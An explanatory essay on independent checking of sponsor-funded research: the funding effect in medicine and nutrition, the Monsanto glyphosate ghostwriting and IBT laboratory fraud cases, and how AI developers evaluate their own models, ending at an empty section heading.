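# Independent checking of sponsor-funded research, in evidence-based policy and in AI safety evaluation

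## How sponsored studies reach policy, and what can go wrong with them

Much of the research behind public decisions comes from organisations that stand to gain or lose from its results. Drug makers run trials of their own drugs, and AI companies run safety tests of their own models. Independent checking, or verification, means that people outside the organisation's control examine the data, method or result of such a study. These checkers may inspect the records, redo the statistics, run the study again or take over its design from the start. These methods differ widely in what they find and what they cost, and they are hard to understand without knowing how a study gets from the people who order it to the people who rely on it.

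### Evidence-based policy and its sponsors

Evidence-based policy is the idea that research on what works should guide what governments do. The phrase became popular in the late 1990s, when Tony Blair's Labour government came to power in Britain on the slogan "what counts is what works". The Australian Productivity Commission's *Strengthening Evidence-Based Policy* defines it as a process that "transparently uses rigorous and tested evidence" to design, carry out and refine policy, and says the evidence should ideally be replicable. The Forum for Youth Investment's *Evidence-based Policy* reports that a US federal commission defined it more loosely, as the application of evidence to inform decisions in government. Under that definition, a company's unpublished in-house test could count as evidence.

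One of the Productivity Commission's examples is Scared Straight, an American programme that took teenagers at risk of offending into prisons to see what life there was like. A meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of several randomised trials, found that such programmes probably raise delinquency compared with doing nothing, even though the idea sounds as if it should work.

Evidence also wins arguments. In the Commission's view, support for cutting Australia's tariffs gathered only once there were numbers on what the tariffs cost the people who lost by them. A party with money at stake therefore has good reason to pay for evidence of its own. The sponsor of a study is whoever commissions or pays for it and gains or loses by its result. Typical cases:

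- A drug maker pays for the clinical trials that it submits to a regulator for permission to sell the drug.
- A pesticide maker pays for the toxicology, largely animal studies, that a regulator uses to judge whether the product is safe.
- The developer of a social programme, say a parenting course, evaluates the programme that it hopes a ministry will buy.
- An AI company tests its own model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

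Charities and governments can be sponsors too. A ministry that pilots its own flagship scheme has a stake in the result. Critics use the term "policy-based evidence making" for research that a government commissions to support a policy it has already chosen.

A conflict of interest is a tie through money, employment, equity, family or ideology that could sway someone's judgement. Checkers can have one as easily as researchers. The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to favour their sponsor more often than comparable studies with other funders do. Researchers have measured it in studies of drugs, food, tobacco and other products.

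### From commission to decision

A drug trial makes a good example, because researchers have spent years tracing where bias gets into such trials. One of them, Lisa Bero of the University of Colorado, presented the findings at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). She and her colleagues find that bias can enter through the research question, the method, the conduct of the study and its publication.

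The sponsor's influence begins with the choice of question, which can skew the evidence even if every result is true. Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. Five tobacco companies funded research through the Center for Indoor Air Research. Its peer-reviewed projects studied topics such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air, and none dealt with secondhand smoke. The center's projects on secondhand smoke appeared in court cases instead of the scientific literature.

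The team next designs the trial, deciding which patients take part, what the new drug is compared with, at what dose, for how long, and which outcome counts. It records these decisions in a protocol. With pre-registration, it also publishes the design and the main outcome before anyone sees the data, so that later changes are visible. Bero finds that sponsored trials usually look no different from others on standard features of a sound trial, such as random allocation and blinding (keeping patients and doctors ignorant of who gets which treatment), largely because regulators require those features. A sponsor who wants to bias a trial would have to do it elsewhere, for instance in the choice of comparison treatment or outcome.

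Hospital staff record what happens to each patient. Statisticians turn these individual patient data into an estimate of the drug's effect, and a published article normally includes only the summary. The sponsor often takes part in the trial. Bero reported that, in a set of 200 industry-funded drug trials, the sponsor was involved in the design of 92 percent, the analysis of 73 percent and the reporting of 87 percent.

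Some sponsored trials are never published. Internal documents from one drug company showed that it would publish a trial only if the drug had a statistically significant benefit. Of 19 industry-sponsored trials of gabapentin for nerve pain, seven were never published, 11 involved selective analysis and four reported their outcomes selectively (a trial could fall into more than one group). Sometimes the authors had replaced the main outcome they had named in advance with one that happened to reach significance. Readers can hardly detect this without comparing the paper with the trial protocol.

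Regulators read the sponsor's dossier, while ministries and panels of doctors read published articles and the systematic reviews that gather them. All of them depend on the evidence that reaches them, and Johnson & Johnson's talc baby powder is an example of what can go wrong. According to *The disinformation playbook* (Reed, Hendlin and colleagues, 2021), the company failed to report at least 12 independent tests, made over 15 years, that found asbestos in the powder. The paper also cites evidence that in 1972 the company deleted the total content of tremolite, an asbestos fibre, from the findings of a test it sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that it chose not to issue a more sensitive testing method. Most of the team work for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Johnson & Johnson withdrew the powder from North America in 2020 but still maintained that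 it was safe when the paper was written. The paper relies on internal documents of a kind that regulators did not have at the time.

### Four faults, and a check for each

The talc story combines several problems that a study can have. These need separating because a check that finds one can miss another.

The data in a study may be invented or corrupt, and in the worst case the study never happened. *Cochrane*, an article on the international network that produces reviews of medical evidence, describes a review that had found fewer deaths with high-dose mannitol, a treatment for head injury. The review had to change after an investigation could not confirm that three trials of the drug had taken place. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* cites a team that screened 374 trials from 18 Cochrane reviews for trustworthiness and judged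 that 95 merited exclusion. Removing them made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six reviews. Failing the screen does not prove fraud, so the 95 are trials that should not be relied on, not necessarily fabricated ones. An audit checks for invented or corrupt data directly, by inspecting records, sites or procedures to see whether the data are real and the team followed the protocol.

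Even when the data are genuine, the analysis may be wrong or selective. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) examined 209 randomised trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. Researchers had pre-registered 93 percent of the trials, but only 79 percent had an adequately registered main outcome, and only 5 percent had a registered analysis plan detailed enough to compare with the analysis eventually done. The submitted results also contained far fewer p-values just above 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance, than just below it. Real effects would not produce a drop at exactly that point, so the most likely cause is that researchers tried several analyses or outcomes and kept those that gave significant results. Reanalysis, a new analysis of the same raw data, can detect this, particularly if the checker also has the protocol.

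A well-conducted study can also produce a misleading result by chance. Under the customary threshold, a drug that does nothing will show a statistically significant benefit in about one trial in forty, and a significant harm in about as many. If a sponsor runs twenty such trials, the chance that at least one favours the drug is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. If the sponsor then publishes only the favourable result, the published evidence will support a useless drug, even though the patients were real and the arithmetic was correct. Replication, in which a new study collects new data on the same question, can expose a chance result.

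Finally, the design may favour the sponsor. A test too insensitive to detect asbestos will find none, even if the laboratory reports its results honestly. Inspecting the laboratory's records or redoing its calculations won't help, and a replication that uses the same method will miss the asbestos too. The remedy is for someone other than the sponsor to design the study and choose who carries it out.

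| Fault | Check that can find or prevent it | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or corrupt data | Audit | Access to sites and original records |
| Faulty or selective analysis | Reanalysis | Raw data, statistical code and the protocol |
| Chance result | Replication | Money, time and new subjects |
| Design that favours the sponsor | Separate design and choice of evaluator | Control over the study before it starts |

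Reanalysis sometimes catches invented data because the fabrication was careless. Investigators at *Anaesthesia*, for example, found repeated patient records and impossible values in spreadsheets. Carefully fabricated data would pass a reanalysis. A failed replication does not by itself show whether the original team cheated, made a mistake or had bad luck.

### Why peer review does not do the job

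Peer review checks less than most people assume. A journal sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the field, usually unpaid, who comment on whether the methods and conclusions look sound. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on misprinted statistics, points out that these reviewers seldom have the data or the code, so they cannot check the most important parts of the analysis, and that they would not realistically have time to anyway.

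Peer reviewers also miss many errors that are visible in the paper itself. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) gave 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, papers with nine major and five minor errors deliberately inserted. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors, depending on the paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing. Nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

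In the *Anaesthesia* trials, the journal's investigators identified the worst problems only where they had raw data. They obtained individual patient data for 138 of the 209 trials and classed 35 of those as "problematic", meaning so compromised that the journal would have had to retract them after publication. They classed none of the other 71 as problematic. Selection may explain some of the difference, since the journal asked for data from the countries that submitted most trials and from authors whose papers it had provisionally accepted. Still, it is hard to believe that all 71 were sound. A standard risk-of-bias checklist was no substitute for the data. It rated 34 percent of the problematic trials as high risk, against 44 percent of a group with milder faults.

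These figures describe medical research in general and do not show that sponsors fabricate data. All the problematic trials came from single centres, and possible conflicts of interest were, if anything, more common among the other trials.

Journals could ask for the data. *Anaesthesia* requested patient data and statistical code for 68 trials under review, and Bramley (2024) reports the results in *Ask, and it shall be given you*. Although 78 percent of the manuscripts did not mention whether data were available, authors supplied data for 87 percent. They clearly supplied code for only 35 percent. For six trials, the request led authors to find errors in their own papers. Bramley did not reanalyse the data, and he suspects that authors are more forthcoming with a journal that is deciding on their paper than with a stranger who writes after publication. Many sponsored studies also never go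 to a journal. A toxicology report can go straight to the regulator, and an AI company publishes its own test results.

### Testing AI systems

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. The model attempts the tasks through a harness, the software that presents each task, gives the model its tools (such as a web browser or a way to run code), limits its time or number of attempts, and collects the answers. The score depends on both the model and the harness, and a better harness can raise it a good deal. Grading is often automated too, using another language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government institutes, explains in its guidance that this automation lets evaluators run very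 large numbers of tests and compare models consistently, but it also warns of limitations.

AI developers test their own models before deciding whether to release them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, describes two stages, both run by the company's internal teams. The teams first assess whether the model could do something seriously dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon (a capability assessment), and then examine the safeguards (a mitigations assessment). The company weighs both assessments and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. It usually publishes its test results and risk judgements in a system card alongside the model. The Forum says outsiders may confirm or supplement this work "where appropriate". The company that sponsors the tests therefore also makes the release decision, whereas a drug maker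 has to persuade a regulator.

All four faults can occur in AI evaluations. The test questions may have leaked into the model's training data, the company may report only the best of several runs, a score based on a handful of attempts may be lucky, and a weak harness may make a model look less capable than it is. The sponsoring company may want a high score on a coding benchmark, which helps to sell the product, but a low score on a test of hacking ability, which makes the product easier to release.

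Who runs the test therefore matters, and the usual labels count parties. A first-party evaluation is one that the developer runs itself. In a second-party evaluation a contractor runs it for the developer. A third-party evaluation is the work of an outside body that is not the developer's agent. The NTIA's *Glossary of Terms*, from a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, makes the same three-way split for what it calls AI audits. (It uses "audit" for any evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria, so an AI audit need not involve anyone inspecting records.)

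Not everyone uses the labels this strictly. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines a third party as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include a colleague from another department. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where a speaker from OpenAI counted two kinds of work as third-party evaluation: testing by outsiders whom the company recruits to look for failures, and specialist assessments by bodies such as government AI safety institutes. These evaluators differ greatly in their distance from the sponsor, even apart from who pays them.

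AI tests are easier to check than drug trials in one respect, because an outsider with the same model, tasks and harness can often repeat a test in days without recruiting patients. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* accordingly proposes that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, to replicate it.

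## How a sponsor's interest changes results, and by how much

Most of the known ways sponsors influence research involve decisions that any study requires, such as what to compare a drug with or whether to publish, and few involve fraud. A sponsor with a stake in the answer can make several of these decisions slightly in its own favor, and the study will still look ordinary to a reader.

### From the question to the journal

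Coca-Cola's preference for exercise research fits a wider pattern. In a study by Fabbri and colleagues, described in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40 percent of the projects sponsored by the food industry dealt with lack of physical activity and 10 percent with highly processed food. At the National Academies workshop, Bero said that gambling companies tend to fund research on the psychology and genetics of people who gamble too much. Bero added that food companies favour studies of single nutrients, which a manufacturer can add to a product, over studies of whole diets. Even if all of these studies are accurate, a ministry that reads them will learn much more about genes and exercise than about gambling products and processed food.

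The comparison treatment is another early choice. Lathyris and colleagues, whose work *Academic vs. industry-sponsored trials* cites, looked at 577 randomised trials involving the 15 companies with the most registered trials in 2006. In 67 percent of them, the treatments all belonged to a single company. Only 18 trials, about 3 percent, compared active drugs from different companies. Beating a placebo shows that a drug works, but a doctor usually wants to know whether it works better than the older and cheaper one, and few of these trials could answer that. Dose offers another way to tilt a comparison. If patients get too little of the rival drug, the sponsor's drug will look more effective, and if they get too much of it, the sponsor's drug will look gentler. (An AI company can do something similar by testing a rival's model with a poor harness.)

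Drug regulators also decide parts of some industry-funded trials' designs. Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018), in *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, surveyed the lead academics on 200 industry-funded trials of drugs, devices and vaccines. Ten of the 80 who answered said a drug regulator had the main say over the comparator, the outcome or the final design. Only two of the ten published articles mentioned the regulator's role. So some placebo arms that seem chosen to favor the sponsor were probably required by a regulator, and readers can't tell which from the article.

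The team also picks the patients and the outcome. A painkiller trial in people in their forties will record few heart attacks, whatever the drug does to the 75-year-olds who later take it. Funders helped choose the outcomes in most of the trials in the survey. A sponsor can also try to change what counts as a finding. Bero described how the tobacco industry promoted research standards under which a study of harm would need to show a larger effect than a study of benefit before anyone took it seriously. Secondhand smoke raises each person's risk only modestly, so such a rule would have excluded most of the evidence against it, even though a small extra risk for millions of people adds up to many deaths.

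Whoever holds the data can choose which results to report after seeing them, as the switched outcomes in the gabapentin trials showed. Academics on a trial often have little to do with analysing the data, which makes it harder for them to prevent such switches. Rasmussen and colleagues read what the 200 articles, nearly all from three leading medical journals, disclosed about who did what. In around half of the trials, the sponsor or a contract research organisation (a firm that runs trials for hire) analysed the data without any academic author. Academics handled every stage alone in only eight trials, and in four of those the lead academic had other financial ties to the funder. In 144 articles, at least some authors declared access to the data, but only nine of these articles specified what sort of data, and only two of the nine meant the raw data.

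Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012, *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*) reviewed the protocols and articles of 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Only one trial had academics enter the data into the study database without the sponsor or a contractor.

The articles mostly disclosed the sponsor's role, so the workshop proceedings exaggerate by reporting that the investigators admitted to a role their articles had denied. Most of the 80 academics called the collaboration beneficial, while nine reported disagreements with the funder and three a delay in publication. But only 29 said that academics had the final say on the design, and ten described a company or contractor employee who worked on the analysis or the write-up without being named in the article.

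Journalists and busy doctors often read little more than a study's conclusions, which leave more room for judgement than its results do. Bero and a colleague compared reviews of the evidence on secondhand smoke, recording each review's topic, year, peer-review status and sponsor. Of these, only the sponsor was associated with the conclusion. Tobacco-funded reviews were, in Bero's words, "almost 90 times more likely" to find secondhand smoke harmless.

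Finally, the sponsor may decide not to publish. Tobacco companies, like the drug company in Bero's earlier example, sometimes decided this before they had a result. In *Uncovering Hidden Bias in Clinical Research*, a podcast interview from Issues in Science and Technology, Bero says their internal documents contain statements to the effect that the company would not publish a given study unless it reached statistical significance. She and her colleagues found something similar at 3M and other makers of PFAS, the long-lasting industrial compounds known as "forever chemicals", which detected harmful effects years before the scientific literature reported them. Results missing from journals are not always secret, though. Blümle and colleagues, also cited in *Academic vs. industry-sponsored trials*, found that the results of industry trials more often appeared in public trial registries and those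 of academic trials more often in journals.

### Ghostwriting and the glyphosate review of 2000

Ghostwriting means that someone writes all or much of a paper without being listed as an author. It doesn't necessarily change the paper's numbers, but it hides information readers use to decide how sceptical to be.

In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review of the safety of glyphosate, the active ingredient of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans under expected conditions of use. None of the three worked for Monsanto, but in the acknowledgements they thanked the company's scientists for "significant contributions", according to Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026).

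In 2017, a lawsuit by people who blamed Roundup for their non-Hodgkin's lymphoma made internal Monsanto emails public. The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes several. In May 2000, Monsanto official Lisa Drake thanked seven employees for three years of work on the study, a review published that year. Their work included "data collection, writing, review" and building relationships with the authors. She said the company planned to use the review to defend Roundup and its Roundup-resistant crops worldwide. In 2015, Monsanto scientist William Heydens suggested saving money on a new paper by having the company write it and outside experts "edit & sign their names so to speak". He reminded his colleagues that they had handled the 2000 review the same way.

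The review stayed in print for eight more years. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, found that researchers and policy documents kept citing it without criticism and that it was among the most cited 0.1 percent of articles on glyphosate. In July 2025 they asked the journal to retract it. Martin van den Berg, one of its two editors-in-chief, said in Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) that theirs was the first complaint he had received, and the journal finished its investigation in a month. The retraction notice went online in November 2025, though Law360's *Journal Editor Retracts Article On Safety Of Roundup Due To 'Critical Issues'* (2025) dates the retraction itself to 5 December. Van den Berg objected that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the review without being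 named, and that it had based its conclusion about cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies although other research existed.

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the acknowledgements adequately disclosed Monsanto's role. Williams's college looked into the matter and found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwritten papers. In July 2026, 66 researchers published a call for the journal to reverse its decision, which van den Berg had already ruled out. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that the journal found no scientific flaw, that the original authors had disclosed their limited access to proprietary studies, and that later panels with access to all the data reached similar conclusions. Christopher Borgert, a consultant, has worked for both Monsanto and Bayer. His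 co-signatories include current and retired Dow scientists and five people from Exponent, a consultancy that 3M hired when it was sued over PFAS.

The signatories' ties do not make them wrong, and they have a point, since the emails cannot settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it in 2015 as "probably carcinogenic to humans", while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it unlikely to be a human carcinogen. But a review consists mostly of judgements about which studies to trust, and readers have to weigh those judgements partly by who made them. Hidden authorship is therefore a serious defect in a review, even if every sentence is accurate.

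The EPA told The New Lede that it had never relied on the 2000 review, but its record on a later paper is harder to defend. In 2013 the toxicologists Larry Kier and David Kirkland published a review concluding that glyphosate does not damage DNA. Mother Jones' *The EPA relied on an influential glyphosate study* (2026) reports that the EPA inspector general's office opened an investigation in 2017, and that one of its agents concluded in a memo that a Monsanto employee had been a ghostwriter, "a form of research misconduct". The EPA did not tell the public, and it cited the paper in its 2020 assessment. Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote it. Bayer objects that the agent worked from a limited set of documents, without sworn testimony from the authors. In June, Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reported that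 the publisher, Taylor & Francis, was investigating that paper and a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, one of Borgert's 66.

This came to light only because a court released a company's email during a lawsuit. Neither peer review nor an inspection of laboratory records would have uncovered any of it.

### How large the funding effect is

Individual cases show that sponsors sometimes influence results. To find out how often, researchers collect many studies, sort them by sponsor and count how many favour the sponsor's product.

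The standard measurement in medicine is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017). They gathered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favourable results and 50 reached favourable conclusions, one would expect about 64 and 67 of every 100 sponsored studies, respectively, to do so. The workshop proceedings give the efficacy figure as "about 30 times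 more likely", which must be a mistake for 30 percent.

The review rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. For harms, it had only four papers, which gave an estimate of 1.37 with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies could therefore report favourable harms results about a third less often than other studies, or almost three times as often. Nineteen papers compared the size of drug effects instead of counting favourable results, but they differed too much to pool. The literature search ended in 2015, and all the review's authors had also written some of the studies it included.

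*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives more recent figures, from 600 trials. Of the 409 with industry funding, 364 (89 percent) favoured the sponsor's product. The share was 92 percent where industry paid for everything and 80 percent where it shared the cost with others. Trials with a public protocol favoured the sponsor about as often as trials without one (90 percent against 84 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance). The 89 percent is probably higher than the share for sponsored trials in general, because the sample includes only highly cited trials and doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a drug that works.

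In nutrition the estimates vary much more. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, collected articles on soft drinks, juice and milk from 1999 to 2003. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, reports that across their 206 articles, the odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid than when industry had not. Among the intervention studies, none of the 16 funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19.

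Readers who mistake a ratio of odds for a ratio of probabilities will overestimate the difference. If half of the independent articles were favourable (odds of one to one), odds four to eight times higher would mean that 80 to 89 percent of the sponsored articles were favourable, so a favourable outcome would be 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely. That is still larger than the effect in medicine, but not vastly larger. Bero's figure of 90 for the smoking reviews is almost certainly a ratio of odds as well.

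A 2016 meta-analysis by Chartres and colleagues pooled earlier nutrition comparisons and found that sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions more often, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Bero cited it at the workshop as linking industry money to favourable results and conclusions, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Rao's *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* found a much smaller gap, with industry-funded nutrition studies reporting only 3.2 percent more positive findings than others. The results may differ partly because the two teams counted different things. A soft-drink maker that pays for a study of obesity hopes for a null result, so a count of positive findings would miss its influence.

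*Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database that screens education research for quality. Evaluations that a programme's developer had carried out or commissioned reported substantially larger average effects than independent ones. Both groups of studies had passed the same screening, so poor basic design is unlikely to explain the gap.

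### Could sponsors simply have better products?

A drug company does laboratory work and small early trials before it pays for a large trial, and it drops drugs that look hopeless. University teams may test riskier ideas. Sponsored trials would then succeed more often even if everyone involved were scrupulous.

The quality checklists are consistent with this defence. In the Cochrane review, sponsored studies did as well as others on follow-up and on reporting the outcomes they had promised, and better on blinding (satisfactory 1.25 times as often, interval 1.05 to 1.50). Lundh and colleagues conclude that industry bias exists and that standard checklists cannot explain it. The comparison doesn't establish the first claim, because any difference in results that remains once quality scores are equal may come from bias the checklists overlook or from better products. The checklists do overlook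 a good deal. For example, a trial against placebo can earn full marks without showing how the treatment compares with the alternatives.

A fairer test holds the product fixed and varies only the sponsor. Bero described a 2020 analysis, again by Chartres and colleagues, of studies on dairy foods and heart disease. The independent studies together showed almost no effect, and the industry-sponsored ones showed a larger effect in dairy's favour. The industry studies may have looked at different foods or people, and Bero warned that many factors can change an effect size. But both groups studied dairy foods, so the idea that firms test only promising products does not explain the difference well. The smoking reviews are a clearer comparison because they all addressed the same question and covered largely the same research. In education, Wolf and colleagues checked whether developers had simply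 evaluated better programmes and found evidence that they had not.

The Cochrane review also found that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (0.83 times as often, interval 0.70 to 0.98, from six papers). Better drugs would not explain this difference, because they would improve the results but give researchers no reason to write conclusions that don't match them. The size of the effect is uncertain because it comes from only six papers and the interval comes close to 1.

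A real part of the excess of favourable conclusions is probably bias, and the documents on gabapentin and tobacco prove that some firms buried or reshaped particular results. The excess of favourable efficacy results in medicine is well measured, but the ratio of 1.27 doesn't show how much of it is bias and how much comes from sponsors choosing good products. It certainly doesn't mean that a quarter of sponsored results are false. On harms, the subject of the glyphosate dispute, the pooled evidence can't support a claim in either direction.

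### Funders and researchers outside industry

All these comparisons set company-funded studies against all other studies. In the drug analysis, Bero explained, the others were funded mostly by governments and nonprofit organisations. The funding effect therefore measures how far the two groups differ, not how close either comes to the truth. If a ministry pressured evaluators into a favourable study of its flagship scheme, that study would be in the comparison group and would make the measured gap smaller.

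Adrian Hernandez of Duke University, another speaker at the National Academies workshop, listed government agencies among the funders that may influence results. He also described a hypothetical case in which a university pays for a young researcher's early trials of a treatment while a patent is pending. The university would have a commercial interest in a good result, although most readers would consider the trials academic.

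Borgert told Undark that academic scientists have their own conflict of interest, because the system rewards them for identifying harms from chemicals and so encourages alarming claims on thin evidence. But Bero argues, in the Issues in Science and Technology interview, that academics' biases do not all point the same way, whereas a sponsor's always favour its product. She also treats papers that dwell on non-financial conflicts as a warning sign of industry involvement.

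Bero's answer works well for a large field in which people hold different views on, say, weight loss. It does not fully answer Borgert's point, because a reward for finding harm would push everyone in the same direction. But Borgert's point cannot explain the Cochrane results on efficacy, because academics who wanted exciting findings would report that drugs work, which would narrow the gap with industry. Bero's answer also does not help with a single ministry and its single programme, where every evaluation has the same sponsor hoping for the same result. Litigation can give researchers a stake too. Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in asking for the retraction of the later glyphosate papers, has served as an expert witness for plaintiffs suing over the weedkiller.

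### How much a positive result should count

Suppose that a ministry is considering a parenting course, and that from experience with similar courses it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that this one works. An honest trial has 80 percent power, which means that it gives a positive result for 80 percent of the courses that work. It also gives a false positive for 5 percent of those that don't. (A positive result here means any statistically significant finding, the usual convention in such sums.)

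Out of 1,000 such courses, 240 of the 300 that work would test positive, as would 35 of the 700 that do not. A positive result therefore comes from a course that works in 240 cases out of 275, so the ministry should raise its belief that the course works from 0.30 to 0.87.

Suppose the developers run the trials and somehow turn 20 percent of the would-be negative results into positive ones. Of the 60 working courses that would have tested negative, 12 now test positive, bringing the number of working courses with positive results to 252. Of the 665 useless courses that would have tested negative, 133 now test positive, bringing their number to 168. Working courses now account for 252 of the 420 positive results, so the ministry should put the probability that a course with a positive result works at only 0.60. Nearly all the drop in reliability comes from the useless courses, because they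 had many more negative results to convert.

More generally, let u be the share of negative results that influence turns positive. A working course then tests positive with probability s = 0.80 + 0.20u, and a useless one with probability f = 0.05 + 0.95u. After a positive result, the probability that the course works is 0.30s / (0.30s + 0.70f).

| Share of negatives turned positive (u) | Useless courses that test positive | Number of positives, relative to honest trials | Belief after a positive result |
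|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 1.26 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 24% | 1.53 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.32 | 0.42 |

With 10 percent influence, positive results are almost exactly 1.27 times as common as without it, which matches Cochrane's ratio. Belief after a positive result should then be about 0.71. But the same ratio appears with no influence at all if sponsors choose better courses to test. If 40 percent of the developers' courses work instead of 30 percent, 320 working courses and 30 useless ones test positive out of 1,000. That total of 350 is again 1.27 times the original 275, but belief after a positive result should now be 0.91. A ministry that knows only the ratio can't tell which belief is right, and for a costly programme the difference could easily change its decision.

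Unlike positive results, negative results are as reliable with sponsor influence as without it in this model. With 20 percent influence, 580 courses still test negative, and 48 of them (8.3 percent) work, compared with 60 of 725 (also 8.3 percent) in honest trials. The model assumes that sponsors can turn a near miss into a positive result as easily as a clear failure, which is doubtful. Near misses are probably easier to turn positive, and they come disproportionately from courses that work. If so, a negative result that a sponsor still publishes would be, if anything, stronger evidence against the course than one from an honest trial.

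## Inspecting laboratories, trial sites and records

The ministry in the last example assumed that the trials had happened and that the results came from real families. An audit checks this by comparing the original records with what the sponsor sent to the regulator. Governments now routinely audit drug and pesticide research, largely because of what happened at one laboratory near Chicago.

### Industrial Bio-Test

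Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), of Northbrook, Illinois, tested chemicals on animals for manufacturers and government agencies. It was the largest private laboratory in the United States and ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35 to 40 percent of those done in private laboratories. Its biggest customer was Monsanto, which in 1969 commissioned two-year rat studies of its PCBs, industrial chemicals that were then turning up in fish and birds worldwide.

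At IBT, loose rats roamed the rooms and chewed the feet of caged rats. Dead animals rotted until their tissue was useless, and staff replaced some of them with live ones without recording it. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, later testified that nobody had weighed the rats for some periods, and that his superior, Paul Wright, made up the missing weights "out of his head". Wright had come to IBT from Monsanto in 1970 and returned to Monsanto as toxicology manager in 1972.

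In 1976 FDA inspectors found that the raw data from IBT's pesticide studies did not match its reports. Monsanto's own account, *Testing fraud* (2005), describes the inspection as routine. The EPA then ordered an audit of every IBT study that supported a pesticide's registration. The auditors judged some of the studies of the original Roundup invalid, and Monsanto repeated them all. In 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted Wright and two other former IBT officials of fraud.

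The inspectors caught IBT by comparing its reports with the records behind them, but this would have missed some changes to the reports' conclusions. In 1975 IBT's draft report described one PCB product as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT's president agreed to the change, which did not require altering any tumour counts.

A wider FDA survey found similar problems at other laboratories, according to *USA Population Safety at Risk* by RQA, an association of research auditors. The FDA responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which took effect in June 1979. The EPA followed with its own version for pesticides and industrial chemicals. Under GLP a laboratory must write the protocol in advance, make one study director responsible for the whole study, and keep the raw data and specimens. It also needs a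 quality assurance unit whose staff take no part in the studies they check, although they work for the laboratory.

In 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used the GLP rules to set up an international system called mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical under GLP and the OECD's standard test methods, the other members must accept the data, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the same animal tests for every market. In return, each government inspects the laboratories on its own territory. A German regulator may therefore rely on a study from Ohio partly because American officials oversee the laboratory there.

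Government inspections of laboratories can be infrequent. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the EPA inspected between 51 and 80 laboratories a year in fiscal 2009 to 2013, out of about 1,400 that produced pesticide studies. At that rate, the EPA would inspect each laboratory once every 18 to 27 years on average. The FDA also inspects laboratories, but the GAO had to recommend that the two agencies tell each other which ones they had visited. These figures are more than a decade old, and the EPA may do better now. Good laboratory practice (GLP) rules did not end fraud. In 1991 the EPA announced an investigation of Craven Laboratories in Texas for allegedly falsifying pesticide data, and prosecutors later brought charges.

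### What happens during an inspection

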